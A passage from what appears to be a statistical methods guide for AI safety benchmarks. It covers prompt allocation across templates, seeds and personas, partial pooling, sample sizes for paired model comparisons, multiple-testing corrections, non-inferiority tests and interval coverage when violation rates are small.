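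The spread is also hard to estimate from a handful of categories. With 12 categories, a 95% interval for the variance of the true rates would run from half the estimate to almost three times it, even without measurement error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compared 42 AI systems and still found that the bootstrap interval for the variance between systems was more than 100% of the estimate. The interval for a measure that depended only on the error variance was within about 7%. Planning around the standard error and treating Φ as a rough guide therefore makes more sense.

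### Whether a grade would flip

For tests with a pass mark λ, Brennan gives another version of the coefficient:

Φ(λ) = (σ²(c) + (μ − λ)²) / (σ²(c) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ))

The new term is the squared distance between the average rate μ and the pass mark. When the average is far from the pass mark, most cells are clearly on one side of it and Φ(λ) is high. Sampling error makes the squared distance look larger than it is when calculated from data, so an analyst should subtract the estimated variance of the observed average.

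Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it is not the probability that a grade is right and can't be directly converted into a number of wrong grades. Zhu compared Φ(λ) with the judge's accuracy on 180 short science answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had marked against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. Across four pass marks, 90% to 96% of the judge's pass or fail decisions were correct, but Φ(λ) was only 0.52 to 0.74. Even when Zhu calculated it from the correct verdicts, which contain no errors, it was only 0.54 to 0.68.

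Zhu recommends a method by Livingston and Lewis for estimating how often a grade would stay the same with another sample of test items. The analyst fits a distribution of true scores to the observed scores and calculates the probability π of passing for each possible true score. Two independent tests give the same grade with probability π² + (1 − π)², and averaging this over the distribution gives the share of grades that would stay the same. The method treats the items as independent, so for clustered prompts the analyst would have to use the effective sample size.

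The next table applies the same idea to cells whose true rates average 8%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The pass mark is 10%. The calculations use normal approximations and clusters of five with ρ = 0.3.

| Prompts per cell | Standard error | Φ | Pairs of cells that keep their order | Φ(λ) | Cells that keep their grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.61 | 71% | 0.64 | 72% |
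| 250 | 2.5 points | 0.79 | 79% | 0.82 | 81% |
| 695 | 1.5 points | 0.91 | 87% | 0.93 | 88% |

Cells differ widely around these averages. With 100 prompts, a cell with a true rate of 8% has about a 31% chance of failing, and two independent sets of prompts would give it different grades 43% of the time. Reducing the chance of failure to 5% takes about 1,100 prompts. A cell whose true rate is exactly 10% has about an even chance of passing at any sample size. No sensible budget can make every grade stable, so a benchmark with pass marks needs a way to mark cells as too close to call.

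### Dividing prompts between templates and seeds

When writers put every seed into every template, the designer has to choose how many of each to use. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives the rule for such a D study: divide each variance component by the sample sizes of the facets it involves. For T templates and S seeds, with one answer to each prompt, this gives

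SE² = (template variance)/T + (seed variance)/S + (remaining variance)/(TS)

The remaining variance includes combinations of seed and template that work unusually well together, as well as the randomness of the model's answers. Suppose that templates account for 10% of the total variance of 0.0736, seeds for 20% and the remainder for 70%. Different ways of making about 400 prompts then give these results:

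| Templates | Seeds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 8.7 points |
| 5 | 80 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 40 | 3.5 points |
| 14 | 28 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 20 | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 4.2 points |

For a fixed number of prompts, the best ratio of templates to seeds equals the ratio of their variances. Seeds have twice the variance of templates here, so the best design has twice as many seeds. But the standard error changes little between 10 and 20 templates, so a designer who knows the variances only roughly will lose little precision. Using very few templates is a more serious mistake, because with five the standard error can't fall below 3.8 points however many seeds are used.

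If new seeds are easy to produce, it's better to use each seed with only one template than to cross seeds with templates. Spreading 400 different seeds over 20 templates, with 20 seeds in each, reduces the standard error to 2.3 points. Crossing takes less writing, because 20 seeds and 20 templates make 400 prompts, and it lets the analyst compare how effective the templates are on the same questions.

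The same rule applies to other facets. In Brennan's writing test, adding a fourth rater hardly reduces the error. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) used a D study to find how many language models and prompts they needed to measure an error the models shared when rating school lessons.

Anand applies the rule to benchmarks that use language models as judges. Judges can disagree about particular AI systems, for example when one judge scores a system higher because of its style. The variance from such disagreements is divided only by the number of judges, so adding test questions doesn't reduce it. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, one judge needed 77 questions to reach a reliability coefficient of 0.75, while two judges needed 30. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions. This limit almost disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers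 instead of scoring each answer separately. The effect may differ in size for a safety judge, which gives a yes/no verdict on one answer at a time, but a designer with one judge should not expect more prompts to remove that judge's biases.

### How many rewordings to write for each seed

New seeds improve precision more than rewordings do, but they usually take more work. Somebody has to think of a realistic request, which only an expert can do in some hazard categories, while a rewording may take a minute.

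Let a be the cost of a new seed and b the cost of each wording, including the cost of running the prompt and judging the answer. With S seeds and m wordings of each, the total cost is S(a + mb). The variance of the rate is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) / S

Multiplying the cost by the variance cancels S and leaves

σ² × (a + mb) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

This product measures how much the designer pays for a given precision. Only two of its terms depend on m after multiplying out: mbρ, which grows with m, and a(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of wordings per seed is

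m = √( (a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

| Cost of a seed relative to a wording | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 |

The five wordings per seed in the running example are therefore a good choice if a seed costs about ten times as much as a wording. At $10 per seed and $1 per wording, achieving a half-width of 5 points costs $750 with five wordings per seed, $1,254 with one, and $1,140 with 20. Any number from three to eight costs less than $800, so the exact choice isn't critical.

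Rewordings written by a language model may cost almost nothing, in which case the formula will give a large number of them. The designer should check that b still includes the cost of judging, especially if people do it. Automatic rewordings may also be more alike than human-written ones, which would raise ρ and lower the best number of wordings.

### Reusing seeds across personas

Writers can save work by adapting the same seed questions for every persona. Suppose they adapt the 20 seeds in the running example for the typical, malicious and vulnerable personas, with five wordings of each seed per persona. The hazard category still has 300 prompts, but they come from 20 seeds instead of 60.

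Each cell's standard error stays at 4.0 points. Comparisons between personas become more precise because an unusually dangerous seed raises every persona's rate, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. If two prompts from the same seed have a correlation of 0.3 whether or not they share a persona, the standard error of the difference between two personas falls from 5.7 points to 3.2.

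The category's overall rate becomes less precise for the same reason. An unlucky choice of seeds affects all three cells, so averaging the cells doesn't remove the error. Each cluster now contains 15 prompts, so the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, and the standard error over 300 prompts is about 3.6 points. With separate seeds for each cell, it would be 2.3 points.

In practice, responses may be less correlated across personas than within one, because a model may refuse a request from a malicious user and answer it for a typical one. If the correlation across personas is 0.15, both effects are smaller, and the standard error is 4.6 points for a difference between personas and 3.0 points for the overall rate.

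The loss of precision in the overall rate comes from having fewer seeds, so designers can avoid it by sharing a larger set.

| Design | Total prompts | One cell | Difference between two personas | Whole category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate seeds per persona, 5 wordings | 300 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 shared seeds, 5 wordings per persona | 300 | 4.0 points | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
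| 60 shared seeds, 2 wordings per persona | 360 | 2.8 points | 2.9 points | 2.3 points |

Sixty shared seeds require no more original questions than the design with separate seeds, and they give equal or better precision everywhere for 60 extra prompts. The main objection is that some questions make sense for only one persona, so insisting on shared seeds may produce artificial prompts or exclude the requests most typical of vulnerable users.

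### Dividing prompts among cells

If every cell gets the same number of prompts, some cells' estimates will be less precise than others. Suppose the true rates in a category are 2% for typical users, 16% for malicious users and 6% for vulnerable users. The variance p(1 − p) is then almost seven times as large for malicious users as for typical ones.

If the goal is the most precise average over the three cells, the best method is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It makes each cell's sample proportional to its weight in the average times its standard deviation. If the goal is error bars of equal width, each sample should be proportional to the cell's variance instead. With 300 prompts, a design effect of 2.2 and separate seeds for each cell, the standard errors are:

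| Allocation (typical / malicious / vulnerable) | Typical | Malicious | Vulnerable | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 100 / 100 / 100 | 2.1 points | 5.4 points | 3.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Neyman: 55 / 150 / 95 | 2.8 points | 4.4 points | 3.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Equal error bars: 30 / 190 / 80 | 3.8 points | 3.9 points | 3.9 points | 2.2 points |

Neyman allocation improves the average by less than 0.2 points here, a small gain for a method that requires knowing the rates in advance. It can also dangerously undersample cells where violations are rare. If a pilot finds no violations in a cell, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns the cell no further prompts, even though rare violations may matter most and take more prompts to find. Setting a minimum number of prompts for every cell prevents this.

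The best allocation also depends on the model, since one model may fail mostly with malicious users and another with vulnerable ones. A benchmark has to serve many models, and equal allocation, though never the best for a particular model, is rarely bad for any of them.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reaches a similar conclusion about a different problem, detecting people's preferences between two models. Lee proves that when all types of prompt are about equally informative, no method does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is. A two-stage method, which screens all types with a few judgments and then concentrates on the most informative, helps only when a few types carry most of the signal, which was uncommon in the chat data Lee examined. Violations may well be more concentrated than preferences, since a model can be safe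 in most cells and unsafe in two or three. A two-stage design could therefore be more useful for safety benchmarks, though Lee's results don't establish this.

When the published result is a grade, extra prompts in a second stage are most useful in cells close to the pass mark and almost useless in a cell that is already 20 points above it.

### Borrowing strength from other cells

A designer who can't afford more prompts can still get better estimates on average by using information from other cells. If a cell's observed rate is much higher than the rates in similar cells, some of the difference is probably luck. Partial pooling moves each estimate towards the average of its group:

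pooled rate = w × (cell's own rate) + (1 − w) × (group average)

The best weight w is the dependability coefficient, which is the variance of the true rates divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. In the running example, w is 0.61. If the group average is 8% and a cell has an observed rate of 16%, the pooled rate is 12.9%. Pooling reduces the typical error over all cells from 4.0 points to 3.1, as much as increasing the prompts per cell from 100 to 165 would. With 695 prompts per cell, w is 0.91 and pooling changes little.

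*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) provides a framework and software for this kind of analysis, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. Its hierarchical Bayesian models jointly estimate the rates, the group averages and the amount of pooling. In one example, each AI model has an overall ability, its ability in each domain varies around that, and its ability in each subdomain varies around the domain's. For a safety benchmark, hazard categories could take the place of domains and cells the place of subdomains. Because the same personas appear across categories, it would be better to add a term for each persona as well. The estimate for malicious users in the self-harm category could then draw on other self-harm prompts and on prompts from malicious users in other categories.

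Luettgau and colleagues say that such models remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their comparison of two AI models doesn't test this, because its four subdomains had between 257 and 3,498 questions each and pooling changed the estimates only slightly. The AI Security Institute claims in its *HiBayES* summary that the method found no meaningful differences in cases where conventional tests did, but in the paper both approaches found that the two AI models differed on the same two benchmarks. On one of these, a set of data-science coding problems, the 95% intervals were 34% to 40% and 47% to 53%. The case for pooling in small cells therefore rests more on statistical theory than on these examples.

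Anyone adapting the example to violation rates should change its Bayesian priors, which are the ranges of values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The prior for the overall average is centred on 50%, far above most violation rates. The prior for the spread between subdomains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is only about 0.7 percentage points at a rate of 8%. Large benchmarks can override such a prior, but in cells of 100 prompts it could pull the estimates almost all the way to the group average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors to check that they are reasonable, which would reveal both problems. The example also treats questions as independent, so a safety version needs a term for each seed.

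A more basic drawback for safety work is that pooling reduces the average error over all cells by biasing the estimates for unusual ones. Suppose one cell in the running example has a true rate of 25% while its group averages 8%. With a weight of 0.61, the pooled rate will be about 18% on average, nearly 7 points too low. The typical error for this cell is 7.7 points with pooling and 6.4 without it, so pooling worsens the estimate for the cell where the model is most dangerous. More prompts reduce the bias, which falls to about 1.5 points with 695 prompts. With fewer, benchmark developers should publish the raw rate next to the pooled one, and a large gap between the two is a good reason to write more seeds for that cell.

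## How many prompts it takes to tell two models apart

Companies choosing between two chatbots and developers comparing a new version of a model with the old one care more about the difference between the two violation rates than about either rate alone. Suppose the first model's true rate in a hazard category is 8% and the second's is 4%. With too few prompts, the second model's observed rate could easily be the same as the first's or higher.

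Evaluators use a significance test to decide whether an observed difference could be luck. The significance level, α, is the probability of finding a significant difference when the true rates are equal, and most researchers set it at 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design detects with the chosen power. A test can still detect smaller differences, but less often. For example, a test with 80% power to detect a 4-point difference detects a 2.8-point difference about half the time.

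### Miller's sample-size formula

At a significance level of 5%, the test declares a difference when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, the observed one varies around δ, and in 80% of repetitions it is above δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, these two points must coincide:

1.96 × SE = δ − 0.84 × SE

The true difference therefore has to be 2.80 standard errors. Miller assumes that both models answer the same n independent prompts and that the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt. He divides the variance of this difference into three parts and solves for n:

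n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85. ω² measures how much the gap between the models' chances of violating varies from prompt to prompt. It would be zero if model A were 4 points more likely to violate on every prompt. σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness of each model's answers to a given prompt, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces the contribution of σ_A² and σ_B² but leaves ω² unchanged.

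In Miller's example, the answers have no randomness, ω² is 1/9 and the target is a difference of 3 points. The formula gives 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But there seems to be a slip in the example. Miller gets 1/9 from two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Each score then has a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so ω² should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which gives 727 questions. (A correlation of 1/3 would give 1/9.)

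If the number of prompts is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √( (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n )

For 198 questions, with ω² still at 1/9 and each σ² at 1/6, Miller reports that sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. (His formula gives 13.3 and 7.6.) Unlimited answers would only reduce it to 6.6 points, because extra answers don't reduce ω².

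### Paired and unpaired comparisons

An analyst who has only two published rates can't match the models' results prompt by prompt. The variances of the two rates then add up, and telling 8% from 4% takes

7.85 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.04² ≈ 550

prompts for each model. If both models answer the same prompts, the analyst can usually manage with fewer.

With one answer per prompt, the difference on a prompt is +1 if only the first model violates, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they agree. Prompts on which they disagree are called discordant. If ψ is the share of prompts that are discordant, the variance of the difference is ψ − δ², which equals the sum of Miller's three terms when K is 1. The formula becomes

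n = 7.85 × (ψ − δ²) / δ²

If 6% of prompts catch only the first model, 2% catch only the second and another 2% catch both, then ψ is 8% and n is about 385. The answer depends heavily on the overlap between the models' failures:

| Only the first violates | Only the second violates | Both violate | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 4% | 189 |
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 287 |
| 6% | 2% | 2% | 385 |
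| 7.7% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 550 |

The rates are 8% and 4% in every row. In the last row the models fail independently of each other, so pairing gains nothing.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) measured the gain from pairing in 40 comparisons between five small open models on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The sample size from the unpaired formula was a median of 2.15 times that from the paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired. For three of the comparisons, Kotawala also drew repeated samples of the recommended size from the real results. The statistical test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of these samples, close to the intended 80%. However, the differences in accuracy were 6 to 10 points, and the normal approximation behind the formula is less reliable for the small counts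 in safety data.

The number of prompts needed depends on ψ, so a single benchmark can have a different minimum detectable effect for every pair of models. In a comparison of methods for answering questions about long videos, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) treats a 3.0-point gain as better evidence than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the 3.0-point gain involved fewer discordant questions.

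Sample-size calculations sometimes leave out ψ. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a safety layer improved two chatbots' responses to people at risk. It based its sample size on Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two rates on a scale that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. With h set at 0.20 (8% against 4% gives 0.17), the minimum was 197 conversations per chatbot, which is 7.85 divided by 0.20², rounded up. The paper did not specify how many conversations would be discordant. A paired comparison needs 197 conversations only if the correlation between results with and without the safety layer is about 0.5. With no correlation, it needs about 393.

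A designer who can't predict ψ can estimate it partway through. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how clinical researchers do this. They count the discordant pairs so far without looking at which treatment did better, then revise the sample size while keeping the original target difference. An evaluator could do the same after the first 200 prompts.

Sampling several answers per prompt can also reduce the number of prompts needed. If half of the variance in the 8% and 4% example comes from randomness in the answers, ten answers per prompt from each model reduce the number of prompts from 385 to about 212. But the judge has to mark about 4,240 answers instead of 770, so this makes sense only when prompts are much more expensive than judging.

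### What a cell of 100 prompts can detect

The usual test for paired yes/no results is McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the discordant prompts, those on which the two models' results differ. If the models are equally safe, each discordant prompt is equally likely to favor either model. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The difference is statistically significant if the p-value is below α.

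The exact version of the test calculates this probability without a normal approximation, so it is a better choice when discordant prompts are few. It is slightly less powerful. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 prompts, its median power was 76%, compared with 80% from the formula. About 10% more prompts would make up the difference.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, calculated the power of the exact test when planning a fairness benchmark for Iraq. The benchmark tests whether a model refuses requests about one social group more often than matched requests about another. The first two columns below come from their calculations, and the third applies them to a cell in which 8% of prompts are discordant.

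| Discordant prompts | Least uneven split detected with 80% power | Prompts in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96:4 | 75 |
| 9 | 91:9 | 113 |
| 15 | 84:16 | 188 |
| 20 | 80:20 | 250 |
| 25 | 77:23 | 313 |

They also find that detecting a 75:25 split takes about 30 discordant pairs. The example has this split, with 6% of prompts catching only the first model and 2% only the second, so 385 prompts would include about 31 discordant pairs.

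A cell of 100 prompts would include only about eight discordant prompts, on which one model responds safely and the other doesn't. The minimum detectable effect is about 8 points, so if the first model's rate of unsafe responses is 8%, the second's would have to be close to zero for the test to detect the improvement reliably. The power to detect a halving, from 8% to 4%, is about 30% by the formula and 17% with the exact test. Even if the discordant prompts split exactly as expected, six against two, the exact p-value is 0.29. With five or fewer discordant prompts, no result can be significant at the 5% level, because even a split of five to none has a p-value of 0.06.

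### Clustering of differences

All these numbers are for independent prompts. When prompts share seeds, the correction for a paired comparison depends on how strongly the differences between the two models cluster by seed. These differences can be much less clustered than one model's results, because the effects of shared seeds partly cancel, as they do between personas. The design effect of 2.2 from the running example (five wordings per seed, ρ = 0.3) describes one model's results, so it can be too large for a paired comparison.

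In the earlier data set of three seeds with four wordings each, the first model violated on three wordings of seed A and nothing else. If a second model violates on two of those three wordings, the difference is 1 on one prompt and 0 on the other eleven. Miller's clustered standard error for a paired difference uses the formula for a single rate, with differences in place of scores. The shorter calculation used earlier gives 6.8 points here. Ignoring the pairing and combining the models' separate clustered standard errors would give 24.5 points. Clustering multiplies the variance of the first model's rate by 2.7 but that of the difference by only 0.7. Three seeds are far too few for a real comparison, but variation between seeds that the two models share also cancels in larger data sets.

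How much cancels depends on whether the models find the same seeds difficult. For two wordings i and j of one seed, the covariance of the differences is

Cov(A_i, A_j) + Cov(B_i, B_j) − Cov(A_i, B_j) − Cov(B_i, A_j)

The first two terms account for clustering within each model, and the last two remove what the models share. The next table applies the formula to the example of 8% against 4%, with five wordings per seed and a ρ of 0.3 for each model. The proportion of discordant prompts stays at 8%, and the correlation between the two models' seed rates varies.

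| Correlation between the models' seed rates | Correlation of differences within a seed | Design effect | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.25 | 480 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.90 | 730 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 2.71 | 1,045 |

Using the single-model design effect of 2.2 to compare two models would call for about 845 prompts. That is far more than needed if both models do poorly on the same seeds, but too few if they do poorly on different ones.

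Miller's clustered sample-size formula doesn't need a separate design effect. It has the same form as the original, but its versions of ω², σ_A² and σ_B² also include the cross-products between different prompts in the same cluster. The designer estimates these three terms from pilot data in which both models answered each prompt many times, because only repeated answers can separate a model's average behaviour on a prompt from its randomness. If the pilot uses part of a larger benchmark, it should include whole clusters. The resulting sample size applies to a benchmark with clusters like those in the pilot, so a design with more wordings per seed needs new estimates.

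A designer who plans to collect one answer per prompt needs to estimate only the sum of the three terms, so a simpler pilot with one answer per prompt from each model is enough.

The clustering of differences varies widely in real comparisons. Kotawala compared each of the ten best models on one version of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 14 subjects averaging 859 questions each, with the next in the ranking. The design effect for the difference had a median of 1.9 but ranged from 1.0 to 31.5. In the most extreme case, one model's advantage was concentrated in particular subjects, and correcting for clustering raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. As with templates, this correction is appropriate only if the 14 subjects represent a wider set of possible subjects.

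Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, compared two ways of giving AI models feedback on code. Each model attempted 36 tasks 13 times with each kind of feedback. The within-task correlation of the paired differences in code correctness ranged from 0.11 to 0.95 across the models with usable estimates, which means design effects of 2.4 to 12.4. For the model with the highest correlation, 468 pairs were worth about 38 independent ones. Lamberti had used a pilot to plan the number of pairs but had treated them as independent, and concludes that adding tasks rather than repetitions would have increased the power. Rewordings of a seed may be less strongly correlated than these repeated attempts at identical tasks, but the results show that pairing doesn't guarantee that the clustering will cancel.

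### Comparing models in many categories

Comparing two models on a benchmark with 12 hazard categories takes 12 tests, and each can show a difference by chance. If the models are equally safe in every category and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 46%.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so each of the 12 tests needs a p-value of at most 0.0042. This raises 1.96 in the formula to 2.87 and the requirement from 385 prompts per category to about 674. For 36 cells, the requirement is about 800 prompts per cell. With only 100 prompts per category, the corrected exact test would usually miss even a fall from 8% to zero, because eight discordant prompts that all go the same way give a p-value of 0.0078, which is above the 0.0042 threshold.

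Holm's method has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with α/12, the next with α/11 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both methods lose power quickly as a study compares more models with one another. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of AI models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared 37 models in pairs, for 666 comparisons. With 100 observations, the correction raised the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.48. Bringing it back to 0.28 would take almost three times as many observations.

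The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the differences the analyst declares. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/12, and declares the first k categories different. Each real difference is easier to detect when more categories differ. The method suits a developer who is looking for categories to investigate and can tolerate a few false alarms.

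The other possibility is a single overall test. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to pool all the pairs for each type of unfair treatment into one test. They will report each domain's result with an interval but no test, and will label any group of fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample. In a safety benchmark, pooling 12 categories of 100 prompts reduces the minimum detectable effect from about 8 points to 2.3. But if the second model is safer in half the categories and more dangerous in the other half, the differences cancel and the pooled test detects no difference. Another test divides each category's difference by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. This detects differences in either direction, but can't show which categories they are in.

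The best method depends on how many categories differ. The next table gives the number of prompts needed per category for 80% power, assuming that prompts are independent, that 8% of them are discordant in every category, and that the differences are 4 points in the same direction. For the first three methods, power is the chance of detecting the difference in a given category.

| Method | All 12 categories differ | Only one differs |
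|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, no correction | 385 | 385 |
| Separate tests, Bonferroni | 674 | 674 |
| Separate tests, Benjamini-Hochberg | about 410 | about 674 |
| One test on pooled prompts | 33 | about 4,700 |
| One test on summed squares | about 71 | about 850 |

A pooled test can therefore detect a general improvement with relatively few prompts, but it is very poor at finding one dangerous category. Finding that category is often more important for a safety benchmark.

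An evaluator comparing more than two models or settings can run one overall test, a test for each pair, or both. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) does both to compare three prompts for sorting documents. Its overall test is Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions, and it compares each pair with an exact McNemar test, using Holm's correction.

An evaluator who tests after every batch of prompts and stops at the first significant result will also push the false alarm rate above 5%. Some stricter thresholds remain valid however often the evaluator tests. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that using such a threshold multiplied the number of questions needed by about 2.15.

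### Showing that two models are equally safe

Two models can differ in safety even when a test finds no significant difference. If six of 100 prompts make only the first model fail and two make only the second fail, the approximate 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points. The models could be equally safe, or the first could be 9 points worse. If four prompts make only the first model fail and four make only the second fail, the observed difference is zero, but the interval is ±5.5 points, so either model could be 5 points worse.

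Lamberti gives an example of a much larger effect that was not statistically significant. More detailed feedback raised one model's share of correct code by 27.6 percentage points, but the minimum detectable effect was 34.9 points, so the experiment could neither establish nor rule out an effect of that size.

To show that a new model is no worse than an old one, an evaluator needs a non-inferiority test. The evaluator first chooses a margin M, the largest acceptable increase in the violation rate. The new model passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase is below M. An equivalence test must also rule out a decrease larger than M, so the whole interval must lie between −M and +M.

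The margin replaces the target difference in the sample-size formula. If the true rates are equal, the variance of the difference is simply ψ, and the number of shared prompts for a non-inferiority test with 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ψ / M²

For an equivalence test, 0.84 becomes 1.28, because the interval has to avoid both limits. If both models violate on 8% of prompts and 8% of prompts are discordant, the requirements are:

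| Margin | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 393 | 526 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 2,102 |
| 1 point | 6,280 | 8,406 |

A margin of 4 points requires a manageable number of prompts, but it would let a new model pass with a true rate of almost 12%, 1.5 times the old model's. The number of prompts needed also changes quickly if the true rates differ slightly. With a margin of 2 points, a new model that is 1 point safer needs about 700 prompts to pass with 80% probability, while one that is 1 point worse needs about 6,300.

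The evaluator should set the margin before seeing the results, because it's easy to find one afterwards that the data satisfy. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive AI judges are to the wording of their instructions, treats changes of less than 0.02 in its score as not practically meaningful, but acknowledges that this threshold was set after the first judge's results. An earlier version with three judges reported no meaningful effect on judgements of factual accuracy. With 24 judges, only four had estimates below the threshold on that task, and ten had too little data to detect an effect as large as the one observed.

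A developer who claims that a new model is no worse in any of 12 categories must pass all 12 tests, so, unlike with tests for a difference, adding categories doesn't increase the risk of a false claim and no Bonferroni correction is necessary. But with 80% power in each category and independent results, a model that is equal in every category passes all 12 tests only 7% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 98% power in each category, which requires roughly 3,280 prompts per category for a margin of 2 points, before any allowance for clustering.

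## Simulations of which intervals can be trusted in small cells

Nobody knows a chatbot's true violation rate in a cell, so real results can't show whether a 95% interval contains it. A coverage simulation avoids the problem by letting the analyst choose the true rate:

1. Choose a true rate, such as 2%, and a design, such as 100 independent prompts.
2. Have a computer generate one set of results at random from that rate.
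3. Calculate the interval as if the rate were unknown.
4. Record whether the interval contains 2%.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. The share of intervals that contain 2% is the coverage.

Coverage estimated by simulation has its own sampling error. For an estimate of 95%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point with 500 repetitions and about 0.2 points with 10,000.

A simulation's results apply only to data like those it generates. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) used 500 repetitions and a true average of 0.5. Clustered intervals reached 95% coverage and unclustered ones fell short, as theory predicts, but a method that works at that average may not work when the true rate is 2%. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, recommends checking methods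 on simulated data that resemble real evaluations. Arawjo's main complaint is that AI developers often draw error bars of one standard error on each side, which cover the true value only about 68% of the time. In small cells, coverage can be even lower. With 100 independent prompts, such bars cover a true rate of 5% about 61% of the time and a true rate of 2% about 46% of the time.

### Normal intervals on small benchmarks

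*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) contains the most direct simulations for AI evaluation. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The normal interval depends on this approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues argue that the approximation is too poor to use with fewer than a few hundred questions.

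The simulations used 100 true success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 in total. They then calculated intervals by several methods at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. Repeating the simulations with five different random seeds changed the coverage by only about 0.1 percentage points.

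At 100 questions, 95% normal-approximation intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, missing it 1.5 times as often as intended. Coverage was lower with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also covered the true rate too rarely. Wilson intervals came close to the intended coverage at every number of questions, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The Bayesian intervals performed about as well as Wilson's. In the simplest version, the analyst first treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After x violations in n prompts, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x, and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% credible interval. For 8 violations in 100 independent prompts, this interval runs from 4.2% to 15.0%, almost the same as Wilson's.

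Part of this result was guaranteed, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that they used as a prior. When the two distributions match and the rest of the model is correct, 95% credible intervals have exactly 95% coverage on average. Their additional simulations are a better test because the true rates were not drawn from the prior. With rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, but this mostly disappeared as the samples grew. Rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95% gave similar results.

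### What changes when violations are rare

Safety benchmarks mostly produce rates near zero, but only a tenth of the rates in the main simulation would have been below 10%. The simulation with a fixed success rate of 95% is the closest match to safety benchmarks, because that rate is equivalent to a violation rate of 5%.

For independent prompts, the binomial distribution gives an interval's exact coverage, so no simulation is needed. The next table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in a cell of 100 prompts.

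| True violation rate | Chance of observing no violations | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 2% | 13% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
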